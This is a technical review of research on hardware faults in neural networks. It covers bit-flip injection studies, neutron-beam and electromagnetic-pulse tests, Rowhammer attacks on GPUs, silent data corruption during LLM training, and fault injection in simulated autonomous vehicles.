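Chai and colleagues' instruction-level study of language models shows most clearly what software injection leaves out. They tested two sizes each of GPT2, Llama3.2 and Qwen3. About 15% to 30% of runs crashed, hung or gave a wrong output after a single bit flip, and over 75% did after eight. Crashes and hangs were a large share of these failures even with one flip, and became the main outcome as the number of flips rose.

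More than 90% of these DUEs came from illegal memory accesses. A flipped bit in an address can make it point outside the memory the program is allowed to use. A test that corrupts only weights and activations leaves addresses intact, so its DUE rate will be close to zero, whatever the real rate is.

The same bits are dangerous to the numerical values at both levels. Flips in the low-order bits caused silent corruption in fewer than 1% of runs, while flips in bit 30, the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit value, caused it in 23.4% of runs on GPT2 and 24.2% on Llama3.2. The DUE rate depended much less on bit position, averaging about 17% even for the low-order bits. Protecting the exponent bits would therefore prevent many silent corruptions but leave most of the crashes.

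Wrong addresses can also cause silent errors. Chai and colleagues traced 200 silent corruptions to the instructions that caused them and found that 178 came from wrong numbers and 22 from wrong addresses. In one address error, the program computed the correct value but wrote it to the wrong place. Range restriction would miss this error because it checks only for abnormally large values, and the misplaced value is ordinary. A checksum on the matrix product could catch such an error if the misplaced value belongs to that product.

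Some parts of the models were much more fragile than others. In the smallest Qwen model, more than 18% of the faults that altered the output of the final layer, which scores the possible next tokens, led to a wrong answer. The figure for the normalisation layers was generally below 2% in all the models. The final layer's fragility is a problem for the evidence on Ranger, the range-restriction tool, because its original campaign on image networks left out the last layer.

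The study covers small models and few inputs, and it assumes that no faults occur in the KV cache, so its percentages are unlikely to apply to a large commercial model. Its explanation of the crashes is more likely to apply, because any program that runs on a GPU has to calculate addresses.

### Three mitigations tested at two levels

Software tests could still be good enough for choosing between mitigations if they rank the mitigations correctly. Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2024) checked whether they do in *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening*. They tested three image classifiers without protection and with Ranger, Adaptive Clipper and Swap ReLU6, three mitigations from the earlier software tests. The classifiers were LeNet5, which reads handwritten digits, and MobileNetV2 and ResNet18, both trained on CIFAR-10, a set of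 tiny colour photographs.

The researchers flipped single bits in the weights at the software level and simulated permanent defects at the instruction level. In each defect, one bit of a register or of an arithmetic unit's input or output is stuck at 0 or 1. They tried every such fault for one chosen thread, which took 10,496 runs for the registers and 1,536 for the arithmetic units. The instruction-level campaigns took about 96 hours on a workstation with one GPU. The software campaigns took about three hours, but on a larger cluster, so the times are not directly comparable.

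Software injection caused critical SDCs in at most 10% of runs, while instruction-level injection caused them in up to 31%. Unprotected MobileNetV2 had up to three times as many critical SDCs with instruction-level injection as with software injection, LeNet5 had almost twice as many, and ResNet18 had about the same number. Software injection never caused a crash, but register faults made up to 47.5% of MobileNetV2 runs crash or hang.

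These figures compare different faults as well as different levels. A flipped bit in a weight changes one number, whereas a stuck bit in a register can corrupt every calculation that passes through it. For a second, fairer comparison, Esposito and colleagues counted how often each stuck bit changed a value, converted the count into a bit error rate, and flipped bits in the weights or activations at similar rates. The table gives ResNet18's accuracy, in percent, in the higher of the two error-rate ranges they used.

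| Condition | No mitigation | Adaptive Clipper | Swap ReLU6 | Ranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 88.14 | 84.13 | 72.80 | 88.14 |
| Software, activations | 73.99 | 75.96 | 70.97 | 80.37 |
| Software, weights | 30.66 | 41.26 | 30.64 | 43.92 |
| Instructions, arithmetic unit | 67.27 | 50.35 | 71.70 | 42.53 |

Ranger ranks first in both software tests but last in the instruction-level test, where it does almost 25 points worse than no protection. An engineer with only the software results would have picked the mitigation that did the most harm at the instruction level. Swap ReLU6 ranks first in the instruction-level test, but it is also a poor choice because it gains 4.4 points when there is a fault and loses 15.3 when there isn't. It would break even only if about 78% of all runs had such a fault.

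Ranger did improve accuracy in some instruction-level tests. In the lower range of error rates, it was again the best of the four options for ResNet18 with arithmetic faults, at 81.95% against 80.28% without protection. With register faults, ResNet18 kept 87.08% accuracy unprotected, and every mitigation lowered it. On MobileNetV2, Ranger helped more at the instruction level than in the software test. It raised accuracy from 34.32% to 68.47% with a faulty arithmetic unit, but only from 66.56% to 69.37% when the software test corrupted the weights. The ranking of the mitigations depends on the network, the faulty component and the error rate as well as on the level of injection.

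One possible reason for the harm is that the defect can corrupt the clipping too. In instruction-level tests, the code that clips the activations runs on the same defective unit as the network, while software tests run it on perfect hardware. Clipping may also turn a patch of corrupted activations into a patch of maximum values, a problem that came up earlier with faulty weights. Esposito and colleagues did not trace the cause, so both explanations are guesses.

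The experiment used networks that are small by current standards, and all its instruction-level faults were permanent and in a single thread on one consumer GPU. Each instruction-level figure in the table covers only the faults whose error rate fell in the given range, and there may not be many of these. The instruction-level results list the same fault-free accuracies for two of the mitigated MobileNetV2 networks as for their ResNet18 counterparts, which looks like a copying mistake. The researchers did not compare either ranking with physical faults, so the instruction-level order is more realistic in principle but unconfirmed.

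The 2025 comparison from the same university, the Politecnico di Torino, is a partial check on these results. Range restriction helped ResNet18 in its simulation of a defective arithmetic unit, so the collapse under Ranger is not a settled result. Engineers should instead act on the finding that the ranking of mitigations changed with the type of fault in both studies.

### What one neutron does to a matrix multiplication

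Beam experiments can show which faults a software test should imitate. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* describes tests of two Nvidia GPUs at facilities in Britain and the United States. The beams delivered neutrons at hundreds of millions of times the natural rate at sea level. Each GPU ran a program repeatedly while a computer checked the outputs and restarted anything that hung. The researchers kept errors below one per 1,000 runs so that they could attribute each error to a single particle. Together, the tests were equivalent to more than 380,000 years of normal operation.

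Most of the computation in these networks is matrix multiplication, so the researchers also tested it on its own and examined which elements of the product were wrong. In most cases a single neutron corrupted several elements. Some errors filled part of a row or column, and others filled a rectangular block. Blocks appear when the fault hits the circuits that schedule or synchronise threads, because a GPU runs its threads in groups of 32 and one bad signal can corrupt the results of the whole group. In the paper's injection experiments, however, a single bit flip always produced exactly one wrong element.

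The shapes help explain why ECC prevents so few critical errors. Faults in protected memory mostly produce single wrong elements or lines. ECC removes these but leaves the blocks, which do more damage. In YOLOv1, an older object-detection network, critical errors made up 8% of silent corruptions with ECC off and 61% with it on.

The shapes also affect whether checksums can correct an error. When a block of elements is wrong, several row and column checksums fail to match at once, so the simple repair for a single wrong element no longer works. The checksum will usually still detect the fault, but the computer has to repeat the calculation.

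To imitate the beam, the researchers modified NVBitFI to inject four kinds of fault. It could flip one bit, replace one result with a random value, or replace a result in all 32 threads of a group with either random values or zeros. They injected 2,000 faults of each kind into YOLOv3, a later object detector, in both 32-bit and 16-bit floating point. The mixture of faults produced 8.66 times as many critical errors as single bit flips alone in the 32-bit version, and 3.53 times as many in the 16-bit version. Its results were also close to those from the beam.

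The agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it appears because the injections used only images on which the beam had caused critical errors, and the network may be unusually fragile on those. An equal mix of four kinds of fault is also a convenient choice, and another mix might fit just as well. The comparison between fault models is more reliable because they all used the same images. It suggests that injecting only single flips can underestimate critical errors severalfold.

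The paper reports failure rates from its beam tests only relative to one another, to avoid disclosing commercially sensitive information. Readers can tell which of two configurations fails more often, but not how often either will fail in a car or a data centre.

### Electromagnetic pulses on small devices

Two 2026 studies by the same three researchers applied electromagnetic pulses to the kind of hardware found in cameras and robots. The first tested the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2, a neural-network chip that plugs into a USB port. The researchers used about 16,000 pulses to search for sensitive spots, then chose one spot and ran 256 trials there on each of three classifiers. In each trial, the classifier processed 512 images and the researchers fired one pulse. The table shows the outcomes when the pulse came during classification.

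| Network | Little or no change | Minor loss of accuracy | Lasting collapse | Hang or device error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 146 | 1 | 61 | 48 |
| ResNet-50 | 122 | 7 | 79 | 48 |
| VGG-11 | 64 | 41 | 48 | 103 |

The most worrying outcome was a lasting collapse, in which accuracy fell below 5% and stayed there until someone reloaded the model, while the device kept returning answers as usual. This happened in 18% to 31% of trials across the three networks, with pulses both before and during the computation. The researchers had picked the spot they targeted because pulses there often caused faults without hanging the device, so these percentages don't show how often collapses would occur in ordinary use.

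Nobody knows exactly what the pulses damaged. It could have been the weights, the compiled instructions or the settings that control how the chip handles data, and any of these would stay corrupted until a reload. A software test that flips weights covers only damage to the weights.

The researchers recorded the full outputs for 22 of the collapses. In 12 of them the network gave the same answer for every image, though that answer differed between collapses. In the other 10 it still gave varied answers, and about 23% of its answers matched the healthy network's. One mitigation the paper suggests is to classify a known reference image from time to time and reload the model if the answer is wrong. A single image would miss about 23% of the collapses with varied answers. Three images would miss about 1% if their results were independent, which they may not be.

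The experiment used one physical device. It also had no matching set of trials without pulses, so some collapses may have had another cause, such as overheating or a fault in the USB connection. The pulses very probably caused most of them, because the collapses usually followed a pulse within seconds and a repeat at another spot gave nearly identical counts on two days.

In the other study, *The Weight of a Bit* (2026), Breier, Kučerák and Hou isolated the effect of the number format. They copied four megabytes of a network's weights to a memory chip without ECC, fired one pulse at it, read the weights back and ran the damaged network on an ordinary GPU. They did this for four classifiers in four formats, which gave 352 damaged networks.

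One pulse flipped between 6% and 7.5% of the bits on average, or at least two million bits in four megabytes. The errors formed a regular pattern across the addresses, with whole runs of bytes overwritten by the same value, and the pattern recurred at the same spot on different days. A test that flips one random bit per run hardly resembles this.

Even so, the results support the software finding that integer weights are more robust. Every 32-bit floating-point network fell to roughly the accuracy of random guessing, and so did nearly all the 16-bit ones. VGG-11 with 8-bit integers was 68.19% accurate before damage to the middle of the network and 68.14% accurate after. If anything, the comparison was biased against integers, since four megabytes hold four times as many 8-bit weights as 32-bit ones.

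Integer formats did not protect the first layers, though. Damage there reduced the same 8-bit VGG-11 to 0.15% accuracy. Those layers are small enough to fit within the damaged four megabytes, whereas only about 0.6% of the weights changed in the huge middle layer. Breier and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that integer formats can limit damage, but not for relying on them alone.

The floating-point collapses may also be easier to notice. About 1.3% of the 32-bit weights became "not a number", a value that spreads through later calculations. A system that checks its output for invalid values could catch many of these otherwise silent failures, then stop and reload the model. Integers have no such value, so a badly damaged integer network gives wrong answers without this warning sign. A test that compares formats only by accuracy does not measure this advantage of floating point.

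### Faults that someone chooses

All these tests, including the beam test, leave the exact fault to chance or physical processes, whereas an attacker can look for the fault that does the most harm. As an invented example, suppose a network has a billion stored bits and flipping any one of 100 of them would be disastrous. A campaign of 100,000 random flips would have a 99% chance of missing all 100. By the 3/n rule, a clean result would support the claim that fewer than 3 flips in 100,000 are disastrous, which still allows for up to 30,000 such bits, and an attacker would need to find only one of them.

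Deliberately chosen bit flips do far more harm than random ones. In earlier work that Breier and colleagues summarise, about 13 well-chosen flips reduced an integer network's accuracy to almost zero. In their own experiment, the pulse flipped about 2.5 million bits in the middle of the 8-bit VGG-11 and hardly changed its accuracy. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that an average over random faults is a poor guide to the worst case. Integer formats limit the damage each flip can do, but an attacker can make up for that by choosing a few especially harmful flips.

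If range restriction stops 97% of random faults, an attacker will look among the remaining 3%, which include faults that keep every activation within its normal range. A test against attackers therefore has to search for harmful faults with the mitigation switched on, and it should report the worst fault found instead of the average. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the mitigation works, because a better search might succeed. Proofs that cover every possible bit flip avoid this problem, but so far only for small networks.

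ECC is a recent practical example. Its usual form can miss an error only if at least three bits flip in the same protected word. If each bit in a 72-bit word flips independently with a probability of one in a billion, the chance of two flips is about 3 × 10^−15 and the chance of three is about 6 × 10^−23. Three flips would then be too unlikely to worry about, but flips are not independent if someone can cause many of them close together.

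Rowhammer attacks flip bits by using a program's own memory accesses to disturb neighbouring memory cells. In 2025, University of Toronto researchers showed that such an attack on an Nvidia GPU could reduce a model's accuracy from about 80% to 1% with a single bit flip, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia warns users some GPUs could be at risk of damaging cyberattack*. Nvidia advised customers to switch on ECC, which stopped that attack.

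In August 2026 the Toronto group published GPUThor, a stronger attack that works with ECC on. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) describes a one-day test on the RTX A6000 workstation card that produced 11 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one silent corruption. ECC still detected most of the failures, but each detected error stopped every program on the card, so an attacker could easily disrupt a shared machine. The researchers also used the attack to gain full control of the host computer.

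ECC worked as designed here, but faults occurred that it was not designed to handle. This is the second kind of failure that Avižienis and colleagues describe. Random single flips would not have revealed this failure, however many were injected.

Nvidia issued a security notice on 21 August, four days before the paper came out. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that there is no patch and that, according to the researchers, a complete fix needs new hardware. The attack caused bit flips on four workstation models with GDDR6 memory. Nvidia says the same patterns caused none on cards with GDDR6X or HBM2e memory.

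The company now advises customers to combine several measures, according to OSG's *NVIDIA GPUThor Rowhammer Security Guidance* (2026), written for the operators of a shared research computing network. Customers are advised to keep ECC on and enable the isolation feature that restricts which parts of the host's memory the GPU can reach. The company also recommends watching for unusual numbers of memory errors, reviewing who shares each GPU, and using data-centre products where more assurance is needed. OSG warns that ECC alone is not a complete mitigation. Much of this advice aims to limit who can cause a fault and how far the damage can spread. Flipping bits in a neural network can't test those measures, so an operator has to check the access controls and isolation settings separately.

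## Faults during training, in experiments and in data centres

All the tests described so far put faults into trained networks. There, a wrong activation affects one answer, and reloading the model repairs a wrong weight. During training, a wrong number can become part of the model, and the only good copy is then one saved before the fault.

In each training step, the forward pass processes a batch of text and computes the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the next tokens. The backward pass then works back through the layers to find each weight's gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. In a large job, thousands of GPUs do this with different text and average their gradients. The optimiser uses the averages to adjust the weights, and every GPU starts the next step from the new weights. One faulty GPU can therefore damage the whole model. Averaging over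 1,000 GPUs divides an error by 1,000, which is enough if the error is small, but an error of 10^30 would still be 10^27.

AdamW, a common optimiser, changes each weight by roughly

learning rate × m / √v,

where m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients and v is a running average of their squares. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, showed that one bad gradient can stop training for good. If the gradient is large enough, v becomes infinite. A running average never recovers from infinity, so the change is zero in every later step and the weight stops learning.

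Most training programs guard against very large gradients by clipping them. If the overall size of the gradients, G, exceeds a limit τ, the program multiplies all of them by τ/G. But if a fault makes G infinite, the multiplier is zero, and the program discards the correct gradients from every GPU along with the faulty one. The optimiser then adjusts the weights using only its averages from earlier steps.

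The job keeps running after the corruption, which may appear later as a spike in the loss or a failure to converge, or nobody may ever notice it. Loss fluctuates in healthy training too, so researchers need a clean run for comparison. Because hardly anyone can afford to repeat a run that costs millions of dollars, injection experiments use small models.

### Injecting faults into small training runs

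Altenbernd and colleagues trained models of 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights on a single GPU. Their tool flipped a bit in the input of a matrix-multiplication instruction and immediately restored it, to imitate a circuit that fails occasionally. In the 60-million-weight model, only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect on the loss. Faults in the backward pass did far more harm than faults in the forward pass, whose effects mostly disappeared within a step.

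The loss after 1,000 steps depended strongly on the fault rate. It was 4.30 for the healthy model, 7.38 with a fault in every step, 4.77 with a fault in one step in ten, 4.33 with one in a hundred, and 4.30 with one in a thousand.

To mitigate faults, they watched for sudden jumps in the size of the weight updates and repeated any suspicious step. They then trained each model for 10,000 steps, with faults occurring in about one step in 100 and lasting up to five steps.

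| Weights in the model | Loss without faults | Loss with faults | With faults and repeated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

A rise of about 0.1 cancelled 3,000 to 4,000 steps of progress. The check slowed training by about 1% and raised no false alarms in the healthy runs. However, the researchers injected faults into two backward-pass calculations chosen because faults there do the most damage, and such faults may also be the easiest to notice. They also switched the injection off while a step was repeated, whereas a defective GPU might make the same mistake again.

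Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, started from the circuits instead. They simulated permanent defects in the design of Nvidia's H100 GPU, choosing the locations in proportion to chip area, and recorded over 6,000 patterns of wrong values. They then replayed the patterns that had escaped the chip's own protections while training GPT-2 models on 16 GPUs, one of which they treated as defective. The campaign consisted of 7,664 complete training runs. Between 57% and 76% of runs, depending on the number format and model size, ended with a perplexity within 1% of normal. These are the results for the model with 124 million weights:

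| Number format | Within 1% of normal | Changed by more than 1% | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 (8-bit floating point) | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8 as the most resilient format because the FP8 runs that finished hardly differed from normal, but FP8 runs also crashed the most. The format therefore suits someone who mainly fears a silently damaged model, but not someone who needs the run to finish.

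Defects that acted in 1% of steps or fewer did not measurably change perplexity, but damage appeared at 5% or more. When the defect acted in every step, the median FP16 run had a perplexity of 28.58, close to the normal 28.54, but the worst 5% of runs were above about 192. Some models with near-normal perplexity did worse on two language tests, so perplexity alone is not enough to show that a model is undamaged.

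A standard safeguard, which skips the update whenever the loss is infinite or "not a number", turned many crashes into brief spikes. It could not help runs in which every value stayed finite while the loss slowly rose, and a few of the FP16 runs that finished still had far too high a perplexity.

The percentages in the table depend on the fault rates the researchers chose to test, so they are not the odds that a real defective GPU is harmless. The finding that earlier faults do more damage is also uncertain, because a defect that starts earlier has more steps in which to act.

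The two studies disagree about the forward pass. Tyagi and colleagues found it among the most fragile parts of training. At high fault rates, faults there crashed about 60% of runs, while faults in the weight gradients mostly corrected themselves. Tyagi and colleagues averaged those gradients over 16 GPUs, which dilutes errors in them, whereas Altenbernd and colleagues had only one GPU. That doesn't explain the forward-pass results, which may differ because the studies used different fault patterns. It would be unwise to leave the forward pass unprotected until someone tests both patterns on the same model.

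### Which attention faults last, and a mitigation based on them

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, distinguished faults with temporary effects from those with lasting effects. They corrupted one type of intermediate result at a time in two models of about 130 million weights, and measured the largest rise in loss and the rise that remained at the end.

Attention uses three sets of numbers for each token, called the query, key and value. The match between one token's query and another's key sets how much the first attends to the second, and the second token's value is the information the first receives. Faults in values caused large jumps in the loss that later training mostly undid, whereas faults in queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but left some of the largest lasting differences. Attention converts the matches into shares between 0 and 1, so even a wildly wrong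 query produces no abnormally large number, and a monitor that looks for extreme values would detect little. The wrong query makes the model attend to the wrong tokens, and the weights adapt to that.

TrainSDC, their mitigation, has three parts:

- It computes the queries and keys twice and compares short fingerprints of the results.
- It compares how much the activations grow at certain layers on each GPU with the median of the other GPUs, and repeats the step if one stands out.
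- It multiplies the loss by 2^15 before the backward pass and divides the gradients by 2^15 before the update.

Scaling a gradient can change whether a bit flip enlarges or shrinks it. A gradient of 2^−20 has the exponent code 107, or 01101011 in binary. The bit worth 16 is 0, so flipping it multiplies the gradient by 65,536. Scaling by 2^15 raises the gradient to 2^−5, which has the code 122, or 01111010. The same bit is now 1, so flipping it divides the gradient by 65,536, which does little harm. Scaling can't make every flip safe, because the highest exponent bit is still 0 and flipping it would still make the gradient far larger.

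Xia and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, both trained from random weights. They injected 813 faults over roughly the same number of steps, and each fault flipped four bits in 10 or 100,000 values. The table shows the increase in perplexity over a clean run.

| Protection | Llama, 10 values | Llama, 100,000 values | Qwen, 10 values | Qwen, 100,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
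| None | 4.04 | diverged | 5.43 | diverged |
| Altenbernd and colleagues' check | 2.49 | 1.25 | 3.24 | 1.14 |
| Double computation of queries and keys only | 4.00 | 21.70 | 5.22 | 28.50 |
| Gradient scaling only | 0.07 | failed | 0.25 | failed |
| All of TrainSDC | −0.003 | 0.17 | −0.001 | 0.18 |

The full method worked very well and slowed training by 1.65% on Llama and 6.76% on Qwen. With 10 wrong values, gradient scaling alone removed at least 95% of the damage, while double computation of queries and keys did almost nothing by itself. This suggests that most of the harm in this test came from the backward pass, as in Altenbernd and colleagues' experiments, even though faults in queries and keys are the most insidious in the forward pass.

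The alarms missed many forward-pass faults. With 10 wrong values, they caught 43% of the faults on Llama and 41% on Qwen. With 100,000, they caught 86% and 78%. The most common misses were in the attention shares and the matches behind them, which are computed just after the double-checked part. The missed faults did little damage in about 800 steps, but this doesn't show how much they would do in a million. The method also assumes that a fault will not recur in the second computation.

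### Training on machines known to be faulty

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied real defects in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*. They obtained 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent data corruption and paired each with a healthy one. Both servers in each pair trained the same model on the same data, using software that fixed the order of every calculation, so any difference in the results came from the hardware.

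Three of the 15 servers produced no errors in the first experiment, while the worst computed 2.9% of the values in attention's forward pass incorrectly. Errors came in bursts, separated by long periods without any. The error in the gradients never exceeded 5.1% of their true size, and it stayed below 2% on 12 of the servers.

When the faulty servers trained a model from scratch, the loss curves were almost the same as on healthy hardware, but the weights drifted steadily away from the healthy model's. The drift was about equally fast on most servers, however many errors they made, which suggests that the errors merely put training on a different path. After fine-tuning (further training of a finished model for a particular task), the models from faulty servers disagreed with the healthy one no more than a model trained on the same data in another order did. Drift alone, which Altenbernd,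 Tyagi and their colleagues also measured, is therefore poor evidence of harm.

On a reading-comprehension task, a model fine-tuned on a healthy server answered 90.79% of questions correctly, while one fine-tuned on a faulty server answered none correctly. The second model's loss had spiked near the end of fine-tuning, leaving no time to recover. The faulty server produced normal models on other tasks, so testing it only on those tasks would have missed the fault.

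Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025), in *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, used 12 faulty servers to find out when such errors matter. At a moderate learning rate, the worst server's final loss was only 0.17% above normal. At ten times that rate, five servers did noticeably worse, and training diverged on one of them. When training started at the same high rate from a healthy checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) taken after 2,000 steps, no server did noticeably worse. The early phase of training is therefore riskier. This is better evidence for that than Tyagi and colleagues' result, because the runs were exposed to faults for similar lengths of time.

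They also tried a form of range restriction, limiting each gradient separately. A tight fixed limit prevented divergence but raised the loss on healthy hardware by 2.2%. A limit that adapted to each weight's recent gradients raised it by 0.6% and left the loss on the worst server 0.83% above that on the healthy one.

One server produced "not a number" values when it trained a model with very wide layers, though it made no errors with the standard model. Neither kind of limit helped, and neither did skipping the affected steps, the safeguard that had done fairly well in *LLM-PRISM*. The server was also producing huge but finite gradients, and training still diverged.

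These experiments ran each model entirely on one faulty server. In a real job that server would be one among hundreds or thousands, so the effects would usually be weaker.

### What data centres have recorded

Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs for 54 days and reported a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). Ma and colleagues report that Meta attributed six interruptions in that period to silent corruption, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models. Meta's six interruptions occurred over 21 million GPU-hours, a rate of one per 3.5 million GPU-hours.

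These counts mostly cover corruption that caused problems. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, looked for corruption whether or not it caused a visible failure. Their system, AEGIS, monitored training at ByteDance for 35 million GPU-hours and found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. Only three of the 18 had caused a visible failure.

AEGIS slowed training by only 0.86% because it uses work that training does anyway. To save memory, training programs often discard activations after the forward pass and compute them again for the backward pass. AEGIS compares fingerprints of the two results, which should match exactly. It also checks a sample of the matrix multiplications with checksums. A third check uses the fact that each token's attention shares add up to 1, so certain column totals must be the same before and after one step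 of the backward pass. This check should catch many of the errors in attention shares that TrainSDC missed. If a checksum looks suspicious, AEGIS repeats the calculation while the GPU would otherwise be idle.

Ma and colleagues found that checksums did not detect errors reliably. Lei and colleagues found that rounding to BF16 hides the errors, so they compute the checksum totals in 32-bit precision before rounding. In an injection test, errors had to be about 10,000 times as large for checksums on BF16 values to detect them comparably well. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest that the earlier checksums failed because the faults in Ma and colleagues' servers lay outside the matrix multiplications, which could be true as well.

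Every GPU that AEGIS flagged produced errors again seconds to days later, so the causes were lasting defects rather than particle strikes. On one GPU, a small training job went wrong in only one of 50 identical runs. Repeating one of its matrix multiplications 920,000 times gave three different wrong answers: almost zero, a large number with the wrong sign, and infinity. The error appeared only for inputs in certain ranges. Another GPU's errors came from one execution unit and formed a regular grid in the output, mostly in groups of four neighbouring values. In a third GPU, a single bit flipped in memory and ECC did not report it.

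In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from the same company. A quarter of the defects appeared in tests before the GPUs went into service, and 40% appeared only after about a year, so screening new hardware is not enough. When the researchers repeated the job that had exposed a defect, some GPUs made an error every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million repeats. Using repetition alone to find a GPU that makes an error once in 10,000 repeats would take almost three times as much computation as the whole training run.

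Standard tests missed most of these GPUs. The vendor's diagnostics found 30% of the confirmed cases in Zheng and colleagues' evaluation, and two of eight in Lei and colleagues'. Some defects were hard to recognise even after they had stopped a job. In one case, a GPU corrupted a count of tokens, the program crashed several lines later with an error about mismatched sizes, and the engineers suspected the code. Hardware faults go unrecorded when operators blame such crashes on software. Software bugs can also be mistaken for hardware faults, as happened with one alarm from AEGIS.

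### How closely injected faults resemble recorded ones

None of the three injection studies matches the records in every respect.

| | How the fault behaves | What it corrupts | How often it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altenbernd and colleagues | Comes and goes | One bit in inputs to matrix multiplication | In up to every step, mostly one in 10 or 100 |
| Tyagi and colleagues | Permanent, acting at random | Patterns from circuit simulation | In 0.1% to 100% of steps |
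| Xia and colleagues | Transient | Four random bits in 10 to 100,000 values | In 1% of steps or nearly all |
| Data-centre records | Permanent, acting irregularly | Single values or regular patterns, often only for certain inputs | Seconds to days apart |

Tyagi and colleagues come closest to real defects because their error patterns come from a real chip design and keep the grouping of the errors. But they decide at random, independently for each step, whether the defect acts, whereas real defects depend on the data and come in bursts. The bursts themselves may not matter much, since in Altenbernd and colleagues' tests a fault lasting nine steps in a row raised the loss to 4.35, and about ten faults scattered over the run raised it to 4.33.

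Injected and real faults may differ more in the type of calculation they affect. Only about 17% of Zheng and colleagues' GPUs first went wrong in plain matrix multiplication. When the researchers tested four of these GPUs in several number formats, all four gave correct results in BF16 and FP16 but wrong results in others, such as 32-bit or 64-bit. The injection studies mostly corrupt 16-bit values. Such faults do occur, as the GPU with the grid of errors shows, but a mitigation that covers only 16-bit matrix multiplication would miss many real defects.

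Faults are also much more frequent in the experiments than in data centres. If a training step takes ten seconds, a defect that acts once a day affects one step in 8,640. Altenbernd and colleagues and Tyagi and colleagues both found no measurable harm when faults affected one step in 1,000. Most defects that act so rarely are therefore probably harmless to the finished model, though a badly timed fault can still ruin it, as the fine-tuning failure showed. The higher rates in the experiments are useful for comparing mitigations but not for estimating risk, and Altenbernd and colleagues describe theirs as stress tests.

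Real defects also affect which mitigations can work. Repeating a calculation and comparing the results often exposes a permanent defect, because the defect acts irregularly. Twelve of AEGIS's 18 detections came from this kind of comparison. But some of Zheng and colleagues' GPUs made an error in every repeat, and comparing two runs on the same GPU misses an error that is identical in both. Their diagnosis system, SDCHunter, avoids this by repeating the work on other GPUs.

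They also tried the same detectors on real defects and on injected faults, which is the most direct comparison available.

| Detector | Real defective GPUs found | Injected faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the loss or the size of the gradients | 25% | 16–17% |
| Limits on the optimiser's running averages | 50% | 33% |
| SDCHunter | 100% | 91% |

The ranking is the same in both columns, which gives some support for using injection to compare detectors. The 100% is less impressive than it looks, because the test is unlikely to have included any GPU that SDCHunter missed. The percentages fit a total of 40 GPUs, the same number that SDCHunter had identified in service. AEGIS's score of eight out of eight has the same problem.

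Monitoring can also change the number of errors. Ma and colleagues found that one server made errors in every step when they compared results once per step, but very few when they compared results after every part of a layer. The extra comparisons kept the hardware less busy. Zheng and colleagues saw error rates fall on two GPUs when they added detailed monitoring.

Field counts are therefore best read as minimums, and the number of missed cases is hard to estimate. Lei and colleagues looked for missed cases by repeating whole jobs and investigating unexplained failures, and found one more faulty GPU, whose error was in a part of the model that AEGIS didn't cover. AEGIS caught three visible failures and missed this one, a detection rate of 75% (95% confidence interval 19% to 99%). Silent cases may be harder to catch than visible ones.

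An operator could get a better estimate by applying Mills's method for software bugs and planting faults in running jobs. The faults would go into copies of the data, so that the model stays intact. Again, it is difficult to make the planted faults as hard to detect as the real ones, because the records contain no examples of undetected real faults.

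## Faults in whole systems: vehicles and AI agents

A car, a drone or a software agent acts on a network's output, observes the result and decides again. In this closed loop, a wrong output may do no harm. If a camera network misses a pedestrian in one frame, the car may speed up for a fraction of a second before the next frame makes it brake. But each action also changes what the system sees next, and some actions can't be undone. If an agent pays the wrong bill, reasoning correctly in the next step won't recover the money. Wildly wrong outputs, such as a steering angle of 10^30 degrees, are often less dangerous than plausible wrong ones because they are easier to reject before the system acts on them.

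### Searching for the dangerous moment

*AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool for injecting faults into a complete simulated car. The tool could corrupt camera images, flip bits, add noise to weights or delay commands, and it counted completed trips and traffic violations per kilometre instead of misclassifications. In preliminary runs, violations rose considerably when the tool delayed the network's commands (by two seconds in one setting), so a correct output can cause a failure if it arrives late.

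In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) tested two industrial driving programs, Nvidia's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo. They injected bit flips into the GPU in 2,400 DriveAV runs. About 1.9% of the faults changed a command to the car, never with dangerous results. Another 7.35% crashed or hung the software, which the researchers expected a backup system to handle. The car stayed safe because new sensor data arrived several times a second, the controller smoothed sudden changes, the software tracked objects between frames, and there was often nothing nearby to hit.

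To find the exceptions, Jha and colleagues defined a safety margin,

δ = d_safe − d_stop,

where d_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop. A fault is critical if δ is positive without it and zero or negative with it. The search starts from a recording of a clean simulated drive. At each moment, a statistical model trained on healthy and faulty runs predicts the car's speed, position and heading one step later if a given fault occurs. The equations of motion then give the new stopping distance, and only faults with a predicted δ of zero or less go to the simulator.

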